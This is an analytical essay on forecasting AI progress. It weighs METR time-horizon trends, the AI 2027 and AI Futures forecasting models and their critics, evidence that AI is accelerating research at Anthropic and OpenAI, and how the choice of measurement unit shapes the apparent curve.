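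The most practical objection is that AI progress depends partly on inputs people can count, such as chips, electricity and money. Nvidia's quarterly revenue from data centres grew about 15-fold in roughly three years, and customers would struggle to finance another 15-fold increase in the next three, however long the trend has lasted. Alexander agrees that such knowledge should take priority over the rule. The rule is for people who distrust detailed models of AI progress but still expect it to stop soon. Alexander asks them either to present their own model or to explain why they reject the default.

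*METR time horizons now 10x/year* presented a forecast that progress would slow once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. Unlike a fitted ceiling, this forecast is based on a cause that other people can check. It predicted slower exponential growth rather than a plateau, and was compatible with a median of about three years until artificial general intelligence. At Anthropic, progress sped up instead because AI helped with the research.

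Forecasters who reason from bottlenecks commonly make that kind of error, because they can see which driver is running out but often not what might replace it.

### Successive S-curves

A series of S-curves can add up to an exponential if new ones keep arriving. Suppose a new S-curve takes over every two years, and each one multiplies the time horizon by ten before levelling off. The horizon then doubles about every 7.2 months, which is close to METR's long-run figure. The overall trend is nearly straight on a logarithmic axis even though each S-curve flattens, so someone can correctly predict that one of them is about to level off and still be wrong about the trend.

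The arithmetic works only if each component multiplies the horizon by about as much as the one before and the components arrive at regular intervals. Nothing guarantees either condition. If the same tenfold gains came every four years, the doubling time would be 14.4 months. If the gains stayed the same size but came irregularly, the trend would alternate between rapid growth and long flat stretches.

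In Alexander's example of aircraft speed records, propellers, turbojets and later engines each improved for a while and then gave way to something faster, until the record stopped rising at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Faster aircraft may have been possible, but there was too little economic or political reason to build them. Similarly, a series of manufacturing innovations cut the price of nails by about 90%, but the price has hardly fallen since the middle of the 20th century.

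AI's history is less clear. Historians usually describe two slumps, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to about 2000, when funding and interest collapsed. The slumps look like gaps between S-curves, but the playing strength of chess programs, one of the few measures available for the whole period, shows no obvious pause.

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists the discoveries that led to today's language models: neural networks in the 1950s, multilayer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer architecture in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022, and reasoning in 2024. The gap before deep learning lasted 43 years, and the later ones lasted seven, five and two. Breakthroughs may be arriving faster, as one would expect with far more researchers and money in the field. But recent advances are easier to count as landmarks, and the discoveries on the list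 did not all improve AI by the same factor. Three recent gaps are also too few for a reliable estimate of the next one. If each breakthrough multiplies the horizon by ten, one every two years would multiply it by about 3,000 over seven years, while a single breakthrough in that time would multiply it by only ten.

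## The case that the curve is steepening

Forecasters who expect superexponential growth may be claiming that measures of AI capability already bend upward on a logarithmic axis, or that theory predicts a bend. The theoretical argument is either that extra length eventually stops making tasks much harder or that AI speeds up the research that improves it. A forecaster can accept the theoretical argument while doubting that the measures already bend, as AI 2027 largely does.

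### Shrinking doublings in AI 2027

AI 2027's timelines model, published in April 2025, estimates when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. One of the model's two methods starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and extends it to a threshold, which Lifland set at ten years of human work and Jurkovic at a month and a half.

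In the model's superexponential option, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland gave this option 45% of the weight and Jurkovic 40%. The table shows how much difference the shortening makes if the first doubling takes five months.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Time on a plain exponential | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work | 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
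| 10 years of work | 16.3 | 81 months | 41 months |

The two thresholds differ by a factor of 80. Using the higher one delays the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder by 31 months on a plain exponential, but by only eight months if each doubling takes less time than the last.

If each doubling takes less time than the last, the forecast depends mostly on how fast the doubling time is assumed to shrink and very little on today's horizon. Starting from one second instead of 15 minutes would delay the ten-year horizon by only about six months, because the curve becomes infinite after 50 months wherever it starts.

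The model also shortens the remaining time to allow for AI speeding up AI research, a separate source of acceleration that it applies to the exponential option too.

### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique of the model. titotal objected, among other things, that "superexponential" describes infinitely many curves and that the model's authors had given little reason for choosing theirs. titotal fitted two superexponential curves, each with three constants, to METR's data. Both fitted closely, but one reached an infinite horizon by 2030 while the other reached only a few months.

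titotal also objected that every simulation started from exactly 15 minutes, although METR's measurements have wide error bars. The model used a recent doubling time too, and nobody knew whether the recent pace would last. When titotal ran the model backwards, it matched neither the horizons METR had measured nor plausible estimates of how much AI had already sped up research.

The authors rejected most of the criticisms but agreed that many different curves fit the data. They attributed the poor match with the past largely to a bug in the code that calculated the research speed-up. Fixing it made Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder about nine months later. After the authors addressed all the errors that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found and made a few smaller improvements, the median from the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability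 of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

Fixing the bug made the superexponential version match past horizons much better and the exponential version match them worse. The authors called this luck, since they had not checked the model against the past before publishing it. They also thought such a check should not be decisive, because METR's early trend combines three sets of tasks with different properties.

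They kept the idea that each doubling could take less time than the last. They conceded that their reasoning in April had been underdeveloped, but after more thought they concluded that they had given superexponential growth too little weight at 45%.

### What the data show without the theory

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, argued that it was unreasonable to put more than about 5% weight on a superexponential fit to METR's 50% horizons. His claim was about the fit to past measurements, and he did not rule out later acceleration from AI that automates research.

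A member of the AI 2027 team mostly agreed with him about the data. The team had included the superexponential option mainly for conceptual reasons and thought the measurements did little to distinguish it from an exponential.

Later data show faster growth after 2024, but a single break fits them about as well as a steepening curve. Epoch AI's forecasting comparison can't distinguish the two either, because Epoch constrained the quadratic, power-law and exponential curves so that they could only steepen. The success of those curves is evidence that growth sped up at some point, but it doesn't show whether growth is still speeding up.

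### Why long tasks might stop getting harder

AI 2027 gives two conceptual reasons for expecting time horizons to grow superexponentially. The first is that an AI system generally much more capable than people would beat them at tasks of every length, so its time horizon would be infinite. No exponential reaches infinity in finite time, so if such a system is possible, growth must become superexponential before it arrives.

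Second, they argue that the ability to work over long stretches generalises. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, but going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year projects mostly takes skill at planning, dividing up the work, noticing mistakes and changing course, which carries over from one long project to another.

Simple probabilities show why a system with such skills might never fail just because a project is long. If an agent has a 1% chance of ruining a project in each hour of work, its chance of success falls to 50% after 69 hours, so it has a 69-hour horizon. Halving the hourly risk would double the horizon, but the horizon stays finite as long as the risk is constant and above zero.

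Suppose the hourly risk of failure is 1% for the first ten hours and then halves every ten hours, because the agent learns the project and builds better checks. The hourly risks never add up to more than 20%, so the chance of success never drops below about 80%. The agent's 50% horizon is therefore infinite, even though it still fails nearly a fifth of the longest projects.

The argument depends on whether real projects behave this way. The risk of failure could instead rise as a long project goes on, because early mistakes affect more of the later work. AI 2027's original forecast contained another objection, which is that METR measures how often an AI system succeeds, not whether it succeeds more often than people do. A system could beat people at every task length and still have a finite horizon if its own success rate kept falling as tasks got longer.

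Hilton was also sceptical that general skills let people complete projects of any length. He has suggested a simple model in which a task is as hard as its hardest part. Each of a task's n parts has a random difficulty, and a system's ability equals the highest of m random draws from the same distribution. The largest of all m + n draws is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that the system succeeds is

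m/(m + n)

This is METR's formula with β = 1 and a horizon of m. Doubling the horizon requires doubling m, however long the tasks already are, so the curve no longer steepens. If the logarithm of m rises steadily, as chess ratings roughly do, the horizon grows exponentially.

Even if AI 2027 is right that horizons must eventually become infinite, that doesn't tell us when growth will steepen. It could stay exponential for another ten doublings first. One version of the AI 2027 model included an option to delay the steepening, but the forecasters found it rather ad hoc and considered removing it.

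### One parameter in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which the same group released in December 2025, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The model links time horizons to effective compute instead of directly to the calendar, so slower data centre construction or faster research would change the forecast dates.

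One parameter sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon becomes. At 1, every doubling requires the same proportional increase in effective compute. At 0.9, each doubling requires an increase 10% smaller than the last, measured on a logarithmic scale. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, this is the same as AI 2027's shrinking doubling times. A value above 1 makes each doubling harder than the last.

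In December, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimated a current doubling time of 5.5 months and thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of three years. The best public model had an 80% horizon of roughly an hour, so reaching three years would require about 12.6 more doublings. With steady growth in effective compute, those doublings would take 69 months at a parameter value of 1, 52 months at 0.95 and 40 months at 0.9.

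The difference can be larger in the full model. When one reader changed only this parameter, setting it to 1, the model forecast the automated coder for 2042. The forecasters' own medians were late 2029 for Kokotajlo and early 2032 for Lifland. The 69-month calculation leads only to 2031, so the parameter can't explain the whole delay to 2042. Slower growth in effective compute probably explains some of the rest, because if doublings don't get shorter, more of them remain for the years when growth has slowed.

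titotal wanted the authors to show that the new model matched real data. METR's exponential had held up for nearly a year by then, while AI 2027's superexponential forecast had not, so titotal thought the authors had to make a strong case for trusting them again.

Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) moved the group's medians earlier, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. They had switched to METR's newer tasks and added three recently tested models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time to 4 months, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo, and he lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

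That last change removes 1.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, it explains at most about six months of the roughly year-and-a-half shift in Kokotajlo's median, and less if each doubling takes less time than the one before. Most of the shift must therefore have come from the faster doubling time and the other updates.

### From time horizons to speed-up and revenue

In its next update, the group relied less on time horizons. Nobody knew how long a horizon an automated coder would need, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed strongly about how doubling times would shrink, and different answers led to vastly different dates.

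The group's preferred replacement was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the forecasters extrapolated the uplift minus 1 and assumed it grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift for an automated coder at 20. The uplift minus 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

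The end point matters much less here than it does for time horizons. If an automated coder required an uplift of 32 instead of 20, it would arrive less than four months later. The starting point matters more, since an automated coder would take 44 months to arrive if the current uplift were 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered something like a lower bound. In the full model, uplift also grows faster than exponentially as the automated coder gets close, but the group thought this mattered far less than the same assumption about time horizons.

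Uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon. In Anthropic's staff surveys, it rose from about 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that uplift minus 1 doubled every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the newest model in the surveys was above Anthropic's long-term trend, and then to five months because colleagues he respected thought growth was slower. Forecasting uplift gives a clearer end point than forecasting time horizons, but the starting point and growth rate are less certain because such surveys are weak evidence.

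The group also gave some weight to revenue. The leading company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters extended this relationship to the revenue they would expect when an automated coder arrives. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers rather than train models.

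Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him about the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three himself. The group avoided looking at most results while choosing inputs, but said it might still have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

The forecasters also compared events with the AI 2027 scenario and found that progress was about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. If it continued at 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Lifland still preferred later dates than the model gave, to allow for mistakes nobody had found yet. He had done the same in 2025, when his own median for a superhuman coder was 2030 and the model's was December 2028.

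### A steeper slope at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most direct evidence that progress has sped up since AI began to help substantially with research. From 12 August to 29 October, a small team studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growth in computing power.

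The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) comes from a piecewise trend in this index, with a break in October 2025. The trend rises by about 29 points a year after the break, which implies about 15 points a year before it. If the index keeps the same relationship to time horizons, a slope 1.9 times as steep would cut a seven-month doubling time to 3.7 months.

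The interval covers only some of the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The 1.4 estimate is consistent with a doubling at Anthropic, but it is a reason not to assume that the whole industry has sped up as much.

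Including the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration only from 1.7 to 1.9, but they matter more for the shape of the trend than for its average slope. thezvi notes that the public models alone could also fit a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after it. The newer internal models are too far above the old slope to fit that pattern.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, notes that two of the internal data points share dates with public models, and infers that they are different versions of the same underlying models. If so, the internal data contain fewer independent observations than there are points on the chart.

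If progress is twice as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, as METR tentatively estimates, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking the 80% figure. The public version shows that opinions inside Anthropic differed. It quotes one researcher who favored an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own team still disagreed about some of them.

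The acceleration could also be larger than estimated. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and the AECI has sometimes understated how much a model's practical impact grew.

### Other explanations for the break

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of posts that began that year, argues in response to METR's assessment that Anthropic may have only just received a boost that OpenAI got earlier. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's models produced that speedup, and Anthropic's showed no similar change until late 2025.

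Each company therefore sped up once, by a factor of about two, and the two breaks do not compound into a fourfold increase in how fast the industry's best models improve. nostalgebraist asks why the second break couldn't be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, reaching Anthropic later. Nobody credited AI coding agents with the 2024 break, because they weren't good enough then.

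This explanation fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's finding that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, but the evidence for that finding is redacted.

Another possible cause, which *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests, is that Mythos Preview belonged to a new and larger class of models. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after announcing Mythos Preview, was only one point above the older trend of 13.6 points a year, according to an Anthropic statement that a reader quotes in the comments. The post estimates that Mythos Preview's training compute was close to the industry's long-run trend but may have been above Anthropic's own. If it was above Anthropic's trend, later progress could slow again as compute returned to that trend.

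METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but dprkay wonders whether this rules out a jump at Mythos or only a change in slope caused by compute. A fit to METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope also matches the data well, and its later slope is 1.63 times the earlier one. If the new slope starts ten weeks after Mythos, to allow time for the model to affect research, the ratio is 1.69. In both fits progress speeds up, but by less than METR's central estimate.

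OpenAI's data give another reason for doubt. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) argues that if AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, it should have had a large effect at OpenAI too, since OpenAI's models are not far behind. OpenAI's researchers have greatly increased their use of AI since July and now write about eight times as much code, but the number of experiments each researcher runs has almost levelled off. That could mean AI is adding little to research, or that researchers are running better experiments on a limited supply of chips.

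### Cotra's argument for compounding

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She did not work on METR's assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. She infers researchers' productivity from the pace of progress, then uses that productivity to project future progress.

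She starts from METR's findings that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled and that AI is the main cause. Anyone who accepts nostalgebraist's explanation rejects this premise and therefore the rest of her argument.

Next, Cotra separates the contribution of better algorithms from that of growth in training compute, as Greenblatt did when he worked out what a fourfold productivity gain would mean. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total pace when they account for two thirds of ordinary progress, and three times as fast when they account for half. She uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the size and cause of the acceleration.

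Her third premise is that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. In the simple economic model she uses, the rate of algorithmic progress is then proportional to the square root of labour, which is an exponent of 0.5, compared with Greenblatt's 0.55. AI must therefore multiply labour by four to nine to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast without extra compute.

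As with Greenblatt's formula, the result depends heavily on the exponent. At 0.3, the low end of his range, speeding up algorithms 2.5-fold would take a 21-fold gain in labour, well above the 12-fold gain Anthropic's staff report, so AI could not have caused the whole acceleration. The model also allows labour to replace computing power without limit. If researchers are mostly waiting for experiments to finish, further gains in labour will do much less. OpenAI's nearly flat number of experiments per researcher is consistent with such a bottleneck.

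Cotra then allows for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster research uses up the easier improvements sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the doubled pace. She estimates that AI now multiplies labour by about ten, as if researchers lived through ten days for every day that passes outside, but she calls this very uncertain. Her estimate is close to the staff's own 12-fold figure, but their answers are too unreliable to confirm it.

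The last premise is that more capable models speed up researchers further, and faster research produces still more capable models.

Over the past year, Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress at the old rate, and its pace doubled. If every further two years' worth of progress doubled the pace again, the next doubling would take nearly nine months, the one after it a little over four, and the one after that about two. The pace would become infinite after about 17 months, or in under nine months if each doubling required only one year's worth of progress.

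The result changes if each doubling of the pace takes more progress than the last. If it takes twice as much each time, the pace keeps doubling about every nine months and never becomes infinite. If it takes four times as much, the doublings take about nine months, then 17, then 35. Cotra's conclusion depends on each doubling taking the same amount of progress, and one observed doubling can't show whether that is true at Anthropic.

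Her own fourth premise is also a reason for caution. If AI's contribution must grow just to hold the pace at twice the old rate, then better models speed up progress further only if they raise that contribution by more than the amount needed to hold that pace.

Money and chips could limit the feedback too. dprkay estimates that OpenAI's 90th-percentile users of AI were spending $7,500 a day on it by mid-August, about double what they spent five weeks earlier. Even if the real cost to OpenAI is a tenth of that, it can afford only a few more doublings unless AI becomes cheaper to run. dprkay also thinks reinforcement learning already uses so much of the training compute that its share may not be able to double again. METR saw no such bottleneck ahead, but Anthropic redacted that analysis as well.

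### One bend or continuing acceleration

A single break in a trend is compatible with very different futures. On METR's two lines, Anthropic's index rises by 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year after it. If the yearly rate had instead risen steadily from 15 points to 43 over the 12 months after October 2025, the index would have gained the same 29 points in that time. The two paths are never more than 3.5 points apart during that year, only about twice the gap between internal and public versions of what seem to be the same models.

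The two projections diverge quickly in the following year, when the index gains another 29 points if the rate stays constant, or 57 if the rate keeps rising as before.

A total's growth rate can also rise while each of its parts grows at a constant rate. Todd gives yearly growth in the combined revenue of leading AI companies as 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and eightfold, at an annualised rate, in 2026. OpenAI's revenue was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If OpenAI grows 3.5-fold and Anthropic tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold when Anthropic starts the year with a fifth of it, and eightfold when Anthropic starts with 70%. The combined growth rate rises as Anthropic's share increases, but it can't exceed tenfold a year unless one of the companies speeds up.

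The best capability score in the industry may come from a different company each year. When a faster-improving company takes the lead, the curve of record scores steepens, even if that company's own progress is steady.

Several successive increases in slope at the same company would be much stronger evidence. dprkay suspects this has begun at Anthropic, with progress at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and about twice the old rate only recently. A steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, so a series of ever steeper lines would mean superexponential growth. But the error bars are large, and dprkay thinks the apparent acceleration could also be just noise.

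## How the unit of measurement decides the shape of the curve

The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen almost in a straight line while METR's time horizons have grown exponentially, although both cover the same years and many of the same models. The two trends are compatible because the same progress can be linear in one unit, exponential in another and S-shaped in a third.

### The same progress in three units

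Suppose the best models gain five points on a capability index every four months, and each five-point gain doubles their time horizon. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports roughly that many points per doubling for the 80% time horizons of models METR has tested. Suppose also that the models take a test with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2, close to Epoch AI's values for ARC-AGI.

| Month | Capability index | Test score | Time horizon |
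|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 5% | 7.5 minutes |
| 4 | 135 | 12% | 15 minutes |
| 8 | 140 | 27% | 30 minutes |
| 12 | 145 | 50% | 1 hour |
| 16 | 150 | 73% | 2 hours |
| 20 | 155 | 88% | 4 hours |
| 24 | 160 | 95% | 8 hours |

The index follows a straight line, the score an S-curve and the horizon an exponential. Someone who tracked only the score would conclude that progress sped up for a year and then slowed down, while someone who tracked the horizon in hours would find that the last four months added more than the previous 20 put together.

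Even the score grows exponentially when converted to odds. The odds of a correct answer start at 1 to 20 and multiply by 2.7 every four months, reaching 20 to 1 after two years.

Real models show the same effect. METR's later estimates put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6's at 719. That gain of 7.1 hours is larger than all earlier gains combined, but it accounts for only 1.3 of the 14.4 doublings since GPT-2. Ability probably did not rise more in the two and a half months between these models than in all the years before, so hours seem a poor unit for ability, even if they are a good unit for the amount of work AI can take on.

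Percentages can also mislead in the other direction. Understanding AI lists scores on the MMLU exam of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. In percentage points, GPT-4.1's gain over GPT-4 was a third of GPT-3's gain over GPT-2. But the practical maximum is about 93%, because some questions contain errors. On a scale that takes the logarithm of each score's distance above the 25% guessing rate divided by its distance below 93%, the later gain is four fifths of the earlier one. With a maximum of 95%, it is a little over half.

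Changing the unit never changes which of two models is ahead. A sudden break in the trend also remains visible after the change, as long as the conversion is smooth. If the pace of progress doubles overnight, the score, the index and the horizon all rise twice as fast just after the break as just before it. But a suitable unit can turn a gradual steepening into a straight line.

Epoch AI found that growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in the logarithm of METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. If horizons always doubled with every five ECI points, both would have sped up at the same time and by the same factor. METR has tested far fewer models, so noise could explain the difference, but the number of ECI points per doubling may also have changed.

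### How Epoch AI spaces the points on its index

Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities of around 200 models from about 40 benchmarks. Many of these models were never tested on the same benchmarks, so the method has to compare them indirectly, through other models.

For example, suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 0.2. An old model gets 50% on the easy test, a new model gets 50% on the hard one, and a third model gets 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. Under Epoch AI's equation, going from 50% to 88% takes ten index points, and so does going from 12% to 50%. The third model is therefore ten points above the old model and ten below the new one, which puts the new model 20 points above the old one.

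This calculation depends on the logistic function. Statisticians often use another S-shaped function, the cumulative normal curve, instead. On the logistic curve, going from 88% to 98% takes 95% as large a gain in ability as going from 50% to 88%. On the normal curve, it takes 75% as large a gain. The two curves nearly coincide for mid-range scores, so the choice matters most when models score close to the maximum.

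Ho and colleagues hope to use a bend in the index's trend as an early warning that AI is speeding up its own development. In simulated data, they could detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But the index has the same weaknesses as the benchmarks it is built from. If companies optimise models for particular benchmarks, the index can rise without the models improving as much on other tasks.

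METR's formula for the probability of success is σ(β(log h − log t)), where h is the time horizon. Epoch AI's formula has the capability C in place of log h. If both formulas describe the same underlying ability, a straight line in the ECI is an exponential in the time horizon. Epoch AI therefore takes the logarithm of METR's horizons before comparing their trend with the ECI's.

At five points per doubling, the growth rates also roughly agree. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Those slopes imply that horizons double every 4.3 and 3.7 months respectively, close to METR's latest figure. OpenAI's slope is only 17% steeper than Epoch AI's in index points, but it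 implies that horizons grow almost tenfold a year instead of sevenfold.

### Tasks that take two to 30 minutes

METR's formula treats every doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty for AI. In October 2026, the statisticians Drew Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their basic equation is

log-odds of success = a − β·f(log t)

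where a is the system's ability and f converts human time into difficulty. METR's formula makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a flexible curve made of joined pieces, which could level off but never fall. They fitted the same f to all 26 systems. It came out close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes.

A second version of the analysis gave each task its own difficulty and accounted for the tendency of repeated attempts to end the same way. When a system tried a task several times, all its attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

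Nguyen and Fithian tested the methods by predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. Both their versions beat the straight-line formula on all 12 accuracy measures. Much of the improvement came from six systems with METR horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, all three methods gave nearly the same success curves.

Where the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, a small gain can lengthen the horizon a lot. Suppose a system passes 50% of two-minute tasks and 46% of 30-minute tasks, so its 50% horizon is two minutes. A successor that does four percentage points better on both has a horizon of 30 minutes. Under METR's formula with β = 1, a system with a 30-minute horizon would pass 94% of two-minute tasks, but this successor passes only 54%.

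A straight line on METR's logarithmic chart means that task length is multiplied by the same factor each year. Ability may not be growing as steadily, because a tenfold increase in task length is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others.

METR's published chart is less distorted than this suggests. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their estimates of each system's ability, the results almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons (R² = 0.996), a closer match than with the horizons from their own method. Each ability estimate uses a system's results on every task, so a flat stretch in one part of the range has little effect on it. METR's chart therefore tracks ability well, even though some of the task lengths on its axis are doubtful.

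This also weakens the idea that the flat stretch caused the rapid growth METR measured in 2024. The ability estimates leave out the conversion into minutes, yet they follow almost the same path.

The conversion matters more for forecasts. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason that difficulty must keep rising at the same rate beyond that. If tasks of 30 to 300 hours are about equally hard for AI, a small gain in ability could push time horizons past one month (167 hours). If difficulty rises steeply instead, horizons could stall while ability keeps improving.

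### Time for one person and time for a team

Cotra argues that long projects split into parts, which is one reason to expect difficulty to level off. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) describes a METR colleague's proposal to measure a task by the calendar time a large team would need instead of the time one person would. Cotra calls these "team time" and "solo time". The two have been very similar on METR's tasks, which take a person between one second and perhaps 20 hours, but they could diverge quickly on longer projects.

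The table gives an invented example in which work divides among people without any loss.

| Month | Longest task AI completes, in team time | People who can share it | The same task in solo time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 hours | 1 | 8 hours |
| 4 | 16 hours | 2 | 32 hours |
| 8 | 32 hours | 8 | 256 hours |
| 12 | 64 hours | 64 | 4,096 hours |

The horizon doubles every four months when measured in team time, but in solo time it grows fourfold, then eightfold, then 16-fold, ending at about two years of full-time work. The steepening depends on how quickly the number of people rises. If the number of people only doubled whenever team time doubled, the solo-time horizon would grow fourfold every four months, which is faster than in team time but still exponential.

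Cotra's argument implies that, on the curve f, difficulty rises more and more slowly as solo time increases. If difficulty eventually stops rising, a system that can pass that level has an infinite time horizon, even though its ability is finite. The infinite horizons in AI 2027's superexponential forecasts could therefore result partly from measuring ability in units of time.

Some work can't be divided among people. Cotra's example is a mathematician who struggles with a hard conjecture for a year before a breakthrough. Ten mathematicians would probably not finish the same work in five weeks. If many valuable projects are like that, solo time and team time will stay closer together than in the table.

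An employer may still care more about solo time. A company that would have paid for 4,096 hours of programming saves those wages if AI does the work, no matter how easily a team could divide it. Solo time is therefore the better unit for forecasting how much labour AI can replace, though team time is probably better for forecasting AI's ability.

METR (2026) has also tried measuring in dollars. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget above which a person would improve something more than the agent would with the same money. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour, and the agents had expenditure horizons of $0 to $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, but the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did.

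The dollar measure counts partial progress, which a pass-or-fail time horizon ignores, and it makes clear how much the agent may spend. But it could stop working as agents improve, because if extra spending on agents comes to improve results as much as extra spending on people, there will be no budget at which people overtake them.

### Benchmarks and work inside AI companies

Naam compares horizons extrapolated from capability-index scores with figures from inside AI companies. Naam estimates that AI can complete real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% success. The extrapolated horizons are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. The Google estimate comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model, and the chart covers only one period.

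OpenAI's figures are consistent with 16 minutes. Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's October success rates gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and a β of 0.66, so the 80% horizon is 2.2 × (1/4)^(1/0.66) hours, or about 16 minutes. The close match is partly luck. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and errors in the agents' tools, but the fit includes no such correction. The fit also extrapolates from tasks of two to eight hours to tasks of a few minutes. If the agents had completed 33% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes.

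The underlying success rates are uncertain too. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents had succeeded, left out unclear cases and estimated how long each task would take a person. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks judged successful needed at least one human intervention. Counting those as failures would have made the gap between benchmarks and real work look larger.

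One possible reply to Naam is that the ratio of 33 compares OpenAI's figures with an extrapolation instead of a measurement. In spring 2026, METR measured an 80% horizon of three hours and six minutes for Mythos Preview, about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

Another possible explanation is that the human times may not be comparable. METR bases its task lengths on generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates assume a specialist, the ratios of 33 and 41 could shrink to about three and four. Naam accepts that this explains part of the gap but points out that the gap is larger than tenfold.

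The tasks may also have changed. OpenAI warns that researchers may delegate different work as agents improve, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If a team assigned equal numbers of both, the agents would succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring fell to a quarter of the tasks, the same agents would succeed 39% of the time.

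A constant gap between benchmarks and real work would push back the forecast dates without changing the growth rate. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so the delay would be about 18 months at METR's latest pace. Naam argues, however, that the gap is widening, which would mean AI is improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks.

### 50% or 80% success

Whether the gap is widening depends partly on the success rate. METR's formula, fitted to OpenAI's success rates for both March and October, gives these horizons:

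| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

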